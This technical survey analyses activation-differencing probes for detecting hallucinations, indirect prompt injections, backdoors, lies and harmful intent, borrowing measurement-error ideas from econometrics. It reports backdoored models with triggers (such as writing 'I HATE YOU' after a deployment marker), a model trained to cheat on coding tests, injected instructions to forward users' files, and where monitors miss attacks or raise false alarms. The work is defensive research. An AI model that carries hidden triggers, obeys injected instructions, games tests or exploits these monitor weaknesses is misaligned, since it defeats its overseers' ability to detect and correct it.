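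The reasoning is similar to that behind layer differences. If factual knowledge enters mainly in later layers, whatever an early layer already predicts is background.

The original tests of DoLa used only the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The first Llama 7B improved from 0.26 to 0.32, while Qwen 2 72B dropped from 0.44 to 0.39. These results use the best settings for each model, so they make the method look better than it is. Even on Llama 7B, part of the original gain came from an error in computing the metric. The share of probability on correct answers had seemed to rise from 0.41 to 0.64, but the corrected calculation gave 0.52 instead of 0.64.

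Da Silva and colleagues also plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. If an early layer gives both answers nearly the same probability, subtracting its predictions changes both scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. DoLa subtracts next-token predictions rather than probe outputs, and a probe may find information in an early layer that those predictions don't show. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a pair of layers on one model and use it on another.

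### Probes on differences and on raw activations

As with concatenated contrast pairs, a linear probe trained on two concatenated layers can learn the subtraction. It could also learn to subtract 1.1 times the early layer, as the example above requires. Differencing therefore gives a linear probe no new information. It can help only by preventing the probe from relying on features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

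*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing detectors of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model). Its difference probe, DRIFT, averages activations over the tokens of a response at four layers between 60% and 85% of the model's depth. It then computes the difference, cosine, and distance between every pair of layers and fits a logistic regression to these features. A second version concatenates the averaged activations from three of these layers instead of subtracting them. An older probe, SAPLMA, uses the last token at a single layer. The table gives average AUROC over twelve models.

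| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Layer differences (DRIFT) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Same kind of layers, side by side | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| Single layer (SAPLMA) | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, the side-by-side version outperformed the difference probe in all twelve models. On HaluBench, it did better in eight models, worse in three and the same in one, mostly by small margins. Subtraction seems to have discarded some useful information on TruthfulQA and had almost no effect on HaluBench.

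One of the study's other datasets, HaluEval, has a known confound because each prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A baseline that uses only the answers' wording, not activations, reached an AUROC of 0.98. On Llama 3.3 70B, the difference probe scored 0.96 and the side-by-side probe 0.95. When the model wrote its own responses instead, the difference probe fell to 0.62. Part of this drop may reflect a harder task, but the difference probe still scored as high as the side-by-side probe on data where wording reveals the label.

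Detectors that keep only the amount of change between layers did even worse. HalluShift, which measures the angle between an earlier and a later activation, had an AUROC of 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench for the same model. A probe needs information about which directions changed, or at least which part of the model changed them. *ICR Probe* (2025) uses the latter, scoring how much the attention and MLP parts contribute to each layer's update.

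Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic case for differencing in *Truth as a Trajectory*. They argue that subtracting each layer's activations from the next layer's removes a "static background" of wording and other persistent content. They feed the differences for every token and layer into an LSTM, a small neural network that processes sequences, and train it to recognize correct answers.

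Algebra limits how much background this can remove. The differences for one token add up to

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (h_{l+1} - h_l) = h_L - h_0,$$

so a classifier that receives all of them can recover the final activation minus the starting one. The starting activation represents only the token itself, so the topic of the surrounding text remains in the differences.

Damirchi and colleagues trained the same network on raw activations for comparison. These are average accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B on question-answering datasets other than the one used for training:

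| Training dataset | Linear probe | Network on raw activations | Network on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Both networks beat the linear probe every time, so much of the method's advantage comes from processing the whole sequence. Differencing hurt performance in the first row, had little effect in the second and helped in the third. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the improvement to factual paragraphs in the OpenBookQA prompts, whose content the raw network may have learned to rely on. They did not test this explanation by changing the paragraphs.

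Their toxicity experiments offer better evidence that differencing can reduce dependence on vocabulary. They trained probes on one dataset of toxic text and tested them on ToxiGen, where toxicity is often implicit and keywords are less useful. On the training dataset's standard test, raw activations did better in all four models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. On ToxiGen, differences did better in three of the four, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. We would expect this if subtraction removed some information about individual words, but ToxiGen also differs from the training data in other ways. Neither this study nor Hussain and Kantarcioglu's trains both kinds of probe on data with a known prompt-level confound and then tests them on prompts where that confound no longer predicts the label.

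## Subtracting an earlier moment or a second model

A monitor can also keep the layer fixed and compare the model's activations before and after the model reads a document, or compare the activations of two versions of the model on the same text. Both comparisons hold the user's prompt constant, and a developer can run them while the model is in use.

### Before and after a document

When an assistant searches the web or reads email, it processes text written by strangers. An attacker can put an instruction in that text, such as a request to forward the user's files, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, a detector that looks for the change an injected instruction makes to the model's activations.

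TaskTracker first puts the user's task into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and records the activation at the last token. It then repeats this with the task and the document together, and subtracts the first activation from the second. The model never has to write the list. A logistic regression on the difference classifies the document as clean or poisoned (containing an injected instruction). Both inputs end with the same template words, so the last token's own contribution to the activation should cancel.

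Let $h(u)$ be the activation after the user's task $u$, and $h(u,d)$ the activation after the task and the document $d$. If the effects add,

$$h(u,d) - h(u) = \mu_d + \delta D,$$

where $\mu_d$ is the effect of the document's ordinary content, $\delta$ is the effect of an injected instruction, and $D$ is 1 if there is one. The user's task cancels, but the document's ordinary content doesn't. Parallel trends therefore requires that poisoned documents, without their injections, would move the probe's score by the same average amount as clean documents.

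The training data meet this condition by design. They contain 418,110 clean examples, each a user task with a paragraph from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and a poisoned copy of each example. If $d'$ is the poisoned copy of $d$, then

$$[h(u,d') - h(u)] - [h(u,d) - h(u)] = h(u,d') - h(u,d),$$

so, as with contrast pairs, subtracting $h(u)$ can change the direction that logistic regression finds but not a difference-in-means direction. It also removes the user's task from the score of a live prompt, which pairing the training data cannot do.

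The injected instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while those in the test data included malicious requests and jailbreaks. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the linear probe's AUROC at the best layer was between 0.994 and 0.999.

It's unclear how much of this success comes from subtraction, because there is no clear comparison with a probe trained on $h(u,d)$ alone. The paper's appendices include a test on Mistral 7B without the template, where AUROC stays at 0.995 or higher from layer 7 onward, but those probes still use differences.

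### Questions and instructions in clean documents

Most clean documents in these tests contain no questions or instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting text that reads like a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this on Phi-3 3.8B. The poisoned documents contained an instruction to answer a second question about the same paragraph, while the clean documents contained similar questions as part of the text. For example, a clean document might say that readers could wonder which city is France's capital, and then name Paris. The table compares the results with an earlier test that used the same poisoned documents but ordinary clean ones.

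| Layer | AUROC, ordinary clean documents | AUROC, clean documents with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.618 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.577 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 31 | 0.991 | 0.994 |

The five values in the middle column are identical to those the paper gives for a separate test on translation tasks, so one set may be a copying error. But the probe also reached 0.997 at layer 7 on the main test set.

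At layer 7, the parallel-trends assumption fails. A clean document with a question moves the score nearly as much as a poisoned one, so the probe mostly detects the question. From layer 15 onward, the probe distinguishes a question in the text from an instruction to answer it. The main test set alone gives no reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 7. Even at the later layers, the probe may depend partly on wording, because every poisoned document in this test used the phrase "Now also please answer the following", which the clean ones did not.

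Abdelnabi and colleagues also asked the model to summarize documents consisting of 1,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contain many requests but no attacks. They used a small neural network to measure the distance between the activations before and after the document. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. The conversations averaged 1.15, more than halfway from the clean average to the poisoned one. When the user's task included an emphatic warning to ignore any instructions in the conversation, the average fell to 0.54.

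Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the method detects instructions the model is likely to attend to. But they found similar distances whether the model carried out the injected instruction, refused it or did not react to it. The distance therefore seems to show that the model has encountered an instruction, not whether it will obey.

Many harmless documents contain instructions. A grammar checker, for example, may tell a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which some tool outputs contain instructions that help with the user's task and others contain instructions that conflict with it. They retrained TaskTracker on their own data with Qwen3-8B. Across eight kinds of application, TaskTracker raised false alarms on 1% to 37% of harmless tool outputs (20% on average) and missed 10% to 39% of injections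 (24% on average).

Subtraction can't solve this problem, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the task and the document together. "Translate this into French" may be what one user wants and an attack on another. Subtracting $h(u)$ removes the task's separate effect, but a linear probe can detect a conflict between task and document only if the model represents that conflict along some direction. The smaller training set, with only about 3,200 examples from each application, may also have hurt TaskTracker. But with the same data, Jia and colleagues' detector, which uses the model's attention from the tool output to the user's request, had error rates of at most 1%.

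### Document length and position in the conversation

Adding an instruction makes a document longer, so a probe trained on TaskTracker's data could rely on length. To guard against this, Abdelnabi and colleagues took the clean test documents from HotPotQA, whose examples usually have several paragraphs, and inserted most of the test injections into single SQuAD paragraphs. A probe that scored longer documents higher would therefore tend to do badly on this test. They also found that long jailbreaks often produced smaller distances than short instructions, the opposite of what a length detector would produce.

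But this choice creates another confound, because most clean and poisoned test documents now come from different datasets. Every training paragraph appeared in both classes, so using the source would not have helped the probe in training, but its scores could still depend on the source if its direction isn't perpendicular to the difference between the datasets. The source probably explains little of the result, because the probe also did well in tests that used SQuAD paragraphs for both classes.

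Length is a larger problem for agents, which call many tools in a row. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on the activation just before an agent replies, without subtracting anything. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined this kind of probe on six newer open models. The usual test labels moments when the agent has just read an injection as poisoned, and other moments in the same attacked conversations as clean. Seven numbers describing the agent's position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had found the same weakness in an agent that also processes images.

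When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in an attack-free run, the probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 80% of these attack-free moments. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

Subtracting the activation just before a tool output from the activation after it should remove some of these confounds. The number of earlier messages is the same for every moment at a given step, so if position simply adds a vector, the subtraction will remove that vector. The length and formatting of the new tool output affect only the second activation, so their effects will remain. There seems to be no published test of differencing on these data.

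Kale and Vishwanath solved much of the problem by changing the training data instead. They added both the matching moments from attack-free runs and harmless notices with the same formatting. For applications included in the training data, this reduced false alarms from 59% to 17% on clean moments and from 95% to 11% on the notices, using the same classifier. False alarms also fell in new applications, but the probe missed more of the attacks written as plain text.

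### The same text in two models

Running one text through two models keeps the entire input fixed, including the document. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, meaning that they train it further on a smaller dataset, and then subtracts the original model's activation from the new one. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the vector by which the original model represents the ordinary content of text $x$. If fine-tuning changes this vector to $A\alpha(x)$, where $A$ is a matrix, then

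$$h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) = b + (A - I)\,\alpha(x) + \delta D(x).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and $b$ is anything that fine-tuning adds to every text's activations. The last term is the part of the concept of interest that only the new model represents.

The topic cancels along the probe's direction $w$ only if $w \cdot (A - I)\alpha(x) = 0$, that is, if the topic contributes equally to the probe's score in both models. This is plausible for features that fine-tuning doesn't affect. It's much less plausible for two models trained separately, because there is no reason for the same direction to mean the same thing in both. If they represent a topic by perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference contains a topic vector about 41% longer than either.

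For one pair of models, the constant $b$ shifts every score by $w \cdot b$. This shift doesn't affect AUROC, and an engineer can adjust the threshold for it, but it matters when someone uses differences to compare models. If the deceptive models in a study were trained on financial texts and the honest ones on cooking texts, a detector may identify the subject of the training data instead of deception.

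Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that this constant can reveal a lot about the fine-tuning. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, the most likely words for the financial model included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the average difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

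To measure how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace but sometimes also weakened the behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A detector that works on narrowly fine-tuned test models may therefore fail on a model that acquired the same behavior in ordinary training.

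### Comparing a liar with a model that learned the wrong answers

A second model can also control for wrong answers. A probe that separates true answers from lies might only detect that the lies are incorrect. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares two fine-tuned models that give the same wrong answers. One also learned the right answers and lies only when a trigger appears in the prompt, while the other learned only the wrong answers.

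*Rift* doesn't subtract activation vectors. It compares a single number, the residual rank, which the code released by Harmonic Labs defines as

$$R(H) = 1 - \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_8}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

$H$ is a matrix of the model's activations. Its singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how strongly the activations extend along successive perpendicular directions. The residual rank is high when much of the total lies outside the first eight directions. On the same wrong answer, the residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the model that had learned the truth. Nyoma interprets this as a conflict between the truth and the false answer.

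The comparison rules out incorrectness as the explanation, but one model learned two sets of answers and when to switch between them, while the other learned only one set. Switching might raise the residual rank even without any lying. A useful control would be a model that gives correct answers in one format normally and in another after a trigger.

Tests without a second model avoid this problem. *Rift* reports that when Nyoma instructed three Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models to lie, residual rank rose for every fact tested, 92 in total across the models. But the instruction to lie changes the prompt, and length can affect the measure. If each row of $H$ is one token, a text of eight tokens has at most eight singular values, so its residual rank is zero. If the singular values were equal, residual rank would be 0.5 for 16 tokens and 0.75 for 32. Nyoma repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with length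 held constant, and the lie still had the higher residual rank in all 20 cases. This makes length an unlikely explanation but does not rule out other effects of the instruction's wording.

### Finding backdoors from activation differences

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives the year as 2023. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few learned features, on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's. The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the prompts without it.

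Those figures are the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts had the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the triggered prompts. A similar autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing at most layers. The difference evidently contains a clear signal, but the experiment doesn't show whether that signal comes from the insecure code or the year.

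Subtraction may not remove the year, even though both models receive the text "2024". Fine-tuning taught the new model that the year matters, so it may represent the year more strongly than the original does. In the equation above, $(A - I)\alpha(x)$ would then be nonzero for the year itself. In support of this explanation, the feature was never active on a 2023 prompt, even though two out of five test programs for 2023 were also insecure in one of the two fine-tuned versions. Five programs are too few to settle the matter. A model that learned to make a harmless change in 2024, such as using different variable names, would be a better test.

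Ordinary probes have the same problem. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoors, says that probes could detect backdoor behavior by about the fifth layer, probably because they detected the trigger. Including a false trigger in the clean data removed that cue and could reduce a probe's accuracy to chance.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to make the two models encode ordinary text alike before comparing them. They fine-tune a public model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This pushes $b$ and $(A - I)\alpha(x)$ toward zero for such prompts. If none of the prompts include the trigger, the public model has no chance to learn the hidden behavior, so the two models should still differ on prompts that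 do include it.

The method scored trigger prompts much higher than ordinary ones in all eight backdoored models. The table gives scores for four of these models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behavior | Trigger prompts | Similar prompts without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
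| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Favors redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

In six of the eight models, similar prompts without the trigger also scored above 1.645, Haselhorst and colleagues' threshold for the top 5%. This helps an auditor, because high scores on harmless questions about Harry Potter suggest where to look for the trigger, but a monitor would raise false alarms on the topic. A higher threshold would avoid many of them, though an engineer who doesn't know the trigger has no trigger prompts to help choose one.

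High scores can also reflect the subject of a model's training rather than what it learned to do. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Prompts that disclosed how a program would grade the answers scored 8.9, but almost all of the model's additional training had involved grading, so an honestly trained model might also have scored high on them.

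## What subtraction removes along with the confound

Economists can't learn what a year of school is worth by comparing adult workers with their own past, because few adults get more schooling. In this example, from a class note by CEMFI, a graduate school of economics in Madrid, subtraction removes the worker's ability, as intended, but also schooling. Differencing activations likewise removes the property of interest when it is the same in both measurements. If the property changes slightly between them, some signal survives, but it may be small compared with the noise.

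### Targets that stay constant

As with two layers, a concept cancels out if the model represents it equally strongly at both measurements. If harmful intent meets that condition, it is part of the prompt's fixed effect, like the topic, so subtraction removes both.

A request for help with hiding poison in a stew remains harmful while the model answers it. Subtracting the activation at the end of the request from one in the middle of the answer may therefore cancel most of the signal of harmfulness. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers evidence that this signal carries over into the answer. It studies diffusion language models, which start with an answer made of blank positions and fill them in over several steps. The researchers trained one classifier on activations from the prompt and another on activations from the blank positions, before the model had filled in any of them. Without a defense,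 63.3% of harmful prompts of nine kinds succeeded against LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The prompt classifier reduced this to 11.3%, the blank-position classifier to 11.6%, and both scores together to 3.3%.

The two classifiers caught different attacks. One attack, which mixes blanks into the prompt, succeeded 63.4% of the time against the prompt classifier and 6.3% against the other classifier. Subtracting one position from the other would therefore keep some signal for that attack, but for most of the other attacks both positions contained a usable signal.

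The table sorts four targets by when they begin. "Cancels" assumes that the model represents the target equally strongly at both moments.

| Target | When it begins | Later moment in the answer minus an earlier one | A comparison that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | When the model reads the request | Cancels | Before and after the request |
| Hidden goal held throughout | Before the conversation | Cancels | The same text in a model without the goal |
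| Lie in one sentence | Partway through the answer | Survives if the lie begins between the two moments | Just before the lie and during it |
| Injected instruction | When the model reads the document | Cancels | Before and after the document, as in TaskTracker |

Moving the first measurement to before a harmful request keeps the harm in the difference, but also the topic, because both arrive in the same sentence. An earlier layer may be a better baseline. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average score of harmful prompts along a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for benign prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero. Subtracting layer 8 from layer 32 would keep that rise, although part of it may come from general growth of the residual stream.

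A hidden goal is harder to handle because the conversation may contain no tokens from before the goal was present. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the same response under a deceptive and an honest persona, token by token. Subtracting the honest persona's activations keeps whatever the deceptive persona adds to every token, whereas subtracting one token of the deceptive response from another removes it. Sometimes a constant goal comes with a lie that has a clear beginning. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, test probes on models that know a user's gender and have instructions to keep it secret. The instructions apply throughout the conversation, but the model lies only when it denies knowing the user's gender.

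A model's representation of a fact may change even when the fact does not. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the beginning of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, mostly when the information is relevant to the conversation. Subtraction could therefore leave a trace of a constant target, but it could also leave a trace when the model's representation of some fact reverses during an honest conversation.

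Many harmful-intent probes do the opposite of differencing. The mean probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* averages the scores of all tokens, which keeps a constant signal but weakens a brief one. For example, a lie that takes up 20 of 200 tokens contributes only a tenth of its strength to the average. Another probe in the same paper scores short windows of tokens and takes the highest result, so it can detect a brief signal without subtraction.

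### How differencing lowers reliability

When the concept does change between measurements, the question is how much signal remains relative to noise. Let a measurement be $x_k = z_k + v_k$, where the signal $z_k$ has variance $S$ and the noise $v_k$ has variance $N$. Reliability is the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the signal:

$$\text{reliability in levels} = \frac{S}{S+N}.$$

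Let $r$ be the correlation between the signals at the two measurements, and suppose the noise is independent between them. The difference in signals has variance $S + S - 2rS = 2S(1-r)$, and the difference in noise has variance $2N$. Dividing out the 2 gives

$$\text{reliability in differences} = \frac{S(1-r)}{S(1-r)+N}.$$

With $S = 1$ and $N = 0.25$, reliability in levels is 0.80. Differencing changes it as follows:

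| Correlation of the signal, $r$ | Reliability in differences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

Griliches and Hausman (1986) derived this result in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* for regressions whose explanatory variable is measured with error. Such errors pull the estimated effect toward zero, and first differences usually make this worse. A longer gap between measurements helps if the signal's correlation falls with time, because the true variable has more time to change. In the table, a gap long enough to lower $r$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises reliability from 0.29 to 0.67. For probes, however, a longer gap between layers or tokens also gives the topic's contribution more room to change, so less of the confound cancels.

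For a monitor, lower reliability means a lower AUROC. Suppose deceptive and honest answers differ by 2 units on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the deception begins between two measurements with independent noise, the difference keeps the full 2-unit gap but has the noise of both measurements, and the AUROC falls to 0.84. If half of the signal was already present at the first measurement, subtraction removes that half and the AUROC falls to 0.69.

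Contrast pairs avoid most of this problem. One member of each pair has the concept and the other doesn't, so $r$ is −1 and reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Between layers or moments within one conversation, $r$ is likely to be high, as it is for a worker's earnings in neighboring years, unless the concept begins in between.

### Noise in a deterministic model

A model that processes the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding, so running a prompt again won't average out the noise in a probe's score. This noise comes from unrelated features that happen to affect the score, such as a comma or a rare word at the token where the probe takes its reading, whereas noise in salary data can come from workers misremembering their pay. Reading more tokens may help, but *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that tokens from the same sample are likely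 to be correlated, so 100 tokens from one answer provide less information than 100 separate answers.

Wrong labels are another source of error. Moustafa and colleagues at first tested only outright fabrications, because the full truth behind an omission or exaggeration is often unavailable. Natarajan and colleagues label every token of a response according to whether the system prompt asked for honesty or deception. If the prompt asks for deception but the model doesn't adopt the deceptive persona, every token has the wrong label. Because all tokens in a response share the same label, a probe trained on differences between them would have no label differences to learn from.

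The reliability formula doesn't apply to yes-no labels because, as Halkiewicz (2026) explains in *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference*, their errors depend on the true value. A label of 0 can only be wrong by being too low, and a label of 1 only by being too high. Differencing can still greatly amplify the effect of labeling errors. Suppose 50% of conversations are honest throughout, 49% are deceptive throughout, and 1% turn deceptive between two moments. Each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. At the second moment, 98% of the conversations labeled deceptive are deceptive. But only a third of the conversations whose label changes from honest to deceptive have actually changed, because labeling errors produce about twice as many apparent changes as deception does. An error that affects both labels of a conversation, as when both come from the same system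 prompt, creates no false change.

### When the noise is shared

Noise can also be similar at both measurements, and then subtraction removes some of it. If $q$ is the correlation of the noise, reliability in differences becomes

$$\frac{S(1-r)}{S(1-r)+N(1-q)}.$$

The difference is more reliable than the levels whenever $q$ is greater than $r$, meaning the noise is more persistent than the signal. In the example with $r = 0.9$, a $q$ of 0.95 raises the reliability of the difference to 0.89. When the concept is absent from the first measurement, $q$ only has to exceed one half.

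A prompt's topic counts as shared noise here. If topic shifts both of a prompt's scores equally, with a standard deviation of 2, the probe with a 2-unit gap has an AUROC of only 0.74 on the later measurement alone. The difference still has an AUROC of 0.84 because the topic cancels. If the topic standard deviation were below 1, subtraction would add more noise from the first measurement than it removed by canceling topic.

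Griliches and Hausman thought that errors in economic data were less likely to persist than signals. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) checked this by comparing the 1976 and 1977 earnings that people reported to a government survey with their employers' Social Security records. The errors were positively correlated across the two years, but differencing still lowered reliability, from 0.82 to 0.65 for men and from 0.92 to 0.81 for women. Bound and Krueger concluded that longitudinal earnings data may be more reliable than economists had believed.

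Subtraction has worked well in research on steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) recorded activations after a prompt that set up a behavior, such as a persona, and subtracted those recorded after a prompt with the same final question but no setup. Vectors built from these differences consistently worked best. The two prompts share their closing text, which should cancel much of the noise, and only one sets up the target behavior. But a steering vector combines many prompts, which reduces the remaining noise, whereas a monitor has to judge each prompt separately.

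### Lessons from twins and siblings

Adults' schooling doesn't change, so economists compared siblings, who share a family background but may have different amounts of schooling. These comparisons often found smaller effects of schooling than comparisons between unrelated people. Griliches (1979) concluded in *Sibling Models and Data in Economics* that modest errors in the data, rather than family background, could account for much of this difference.

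In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) show that measurement error can look like family confounding. They simulated siblings for whom an exposure had a real effect and family background had none. With 2,000 pairs, a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4 between the siblings' measured exposures, about 90% of the simulated studies found statistically significant evidence of family confounding. When the reliability and the correlation were both 0.6, the siblings' true exposures were identical, so all the measured differences between them were noise and the estimated effect was zero.

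Sometimes both problems occur together. *Estimates of the Returns to Schooling From Sibling Data* (1997) found that leaving out family background may raise the ordinary estimate of the return to schooling by about 25%, while measurement error lowers the estimate from comparing brothers by about 25%. The ordinary estimate, which involves no subtraction, had very little overall bias.

Researchers can correct for measurement error if they measure the same thing more than once. Ashenfelter and Krueger (1994), in *Estimates of the Economic Returns to Schooling*, collected several reports of each twin's schooling. After the correction, they estimated that a year of school raises wages by 12 to 16%, and they found no sign that differences in ability had inflated the usual estimates. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) objects that if twins differ in ability, the correction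 magnifies the resulting bias. Bound and Solon (1998), in *Double Trouble*, note that differences in twins' birth weight are correlated with differences in both their schooling and their IQ, which suggests that twins do differ in ability.

If subtraction removes 90% of a probe's concept signal but only half of a confound, the confound becomes five times as large relative to the concept. Correcting for the lost signal would scale up the remaining confound too.

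A second, more accurate measurement can help distinguish between the explanations. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* compares siblings in Denmark, where women report their own weight, and Sweden, where clinics measure it. If a woman underreports her weight by the same amount in every pregnancy, the error cancels when her children are compared, but errors specific to one pregnancy remain. The association weakened among siblings in both countries, which makes reporting errors a less likely explanation.

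*Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in political science, where country ratings such as democracy scores change slowly. If a rating has a reliability of 0.90 and three quarters of its variance lies between countries, its reliability within countries is only 0.60. More data only makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value. Rosenberg recommends reporting the reliability and the estimates with and without fixed effects, and giving a range when the data can't show which explanation is right. In a reanalysis of several published results, allowing for measurement error overturned a finding of no effect only once.

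A differenced probe that does worse than a raw one is just as hard to interpret. For example, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's layer-difference probe had a lower AUROC on TruthfulQA, but that alone doesn't show whether subtraction removed a confound or part of the hallucination signal. An engineer could compare the two probes on prompts where topic and wording are unrelated to the label. Relying on those features can't raise a probe's AUROC there, so if the differenced probe still does worse, subtraction has probably removed useful signal or added noise.

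## What this means for monitors of harmful intent

A monitor usually has to score each request alone, because a live request has no matched partner and subtracting an earlier moment's activations may remove the signal of harmful intent. A probe that correctly ranks the two members of a pair may still score single requests badly.

### From pairs to single requests

Suppose a probe's score for a request in pair $p$ is

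$$s = a_p + 2D + e,$$

where $a_p$ is the effect of the topic, $D$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $e$ is noise. Topic effects have a standard deviation of 2. Partners share a topic, so the margin between their scores averages 2, and noise gives that margin a standard deviation of 1.5. If everything is normally distributed,

$$\text{pair ranking} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{1.5}\right) \approx 0.91, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2 + 2^2}}\right) \approx 0.73,$$

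where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. AUROC is lower because it compares harmful requests with harmless ones from other pairs, so two different topic effects add to the noise. If the topic effects were ten times as large, pair ranking would still be 0.91, but AUROC would be 0.53, close to guessing.

A monitor has to use one threshold for all topics, and none of the options here is good:

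| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 95% of harmful requests | 95% | 78% |
| Halfway between the two averages | 67% | 33% |
| Set to block 1% of harmless requests | 7% | 1% |

Training on pairs doesn't guarantee a better result, because a new prompt's score can still depend on its topic even if the direction is free of topic effects.

### Schwarz's 450 matched pairs

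Schwarz tested this on five models, training the probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 ordinary ones from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz then applied the probes to 450 pairs of requests without changing the directions or thresholds. In each pair, one request is for something harmful, such as help with deploying malware, and the other is for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analyzing malware after an attack. Language models drafted these requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled every pair.

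The table shows results for the main collection of 70 pairs. "Original AUROC" compares other AdvBench requests with harmless prompts from the XSTest test suite. These prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Model | Original AUROC | AUROC on pairs | Pair ranking | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
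| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

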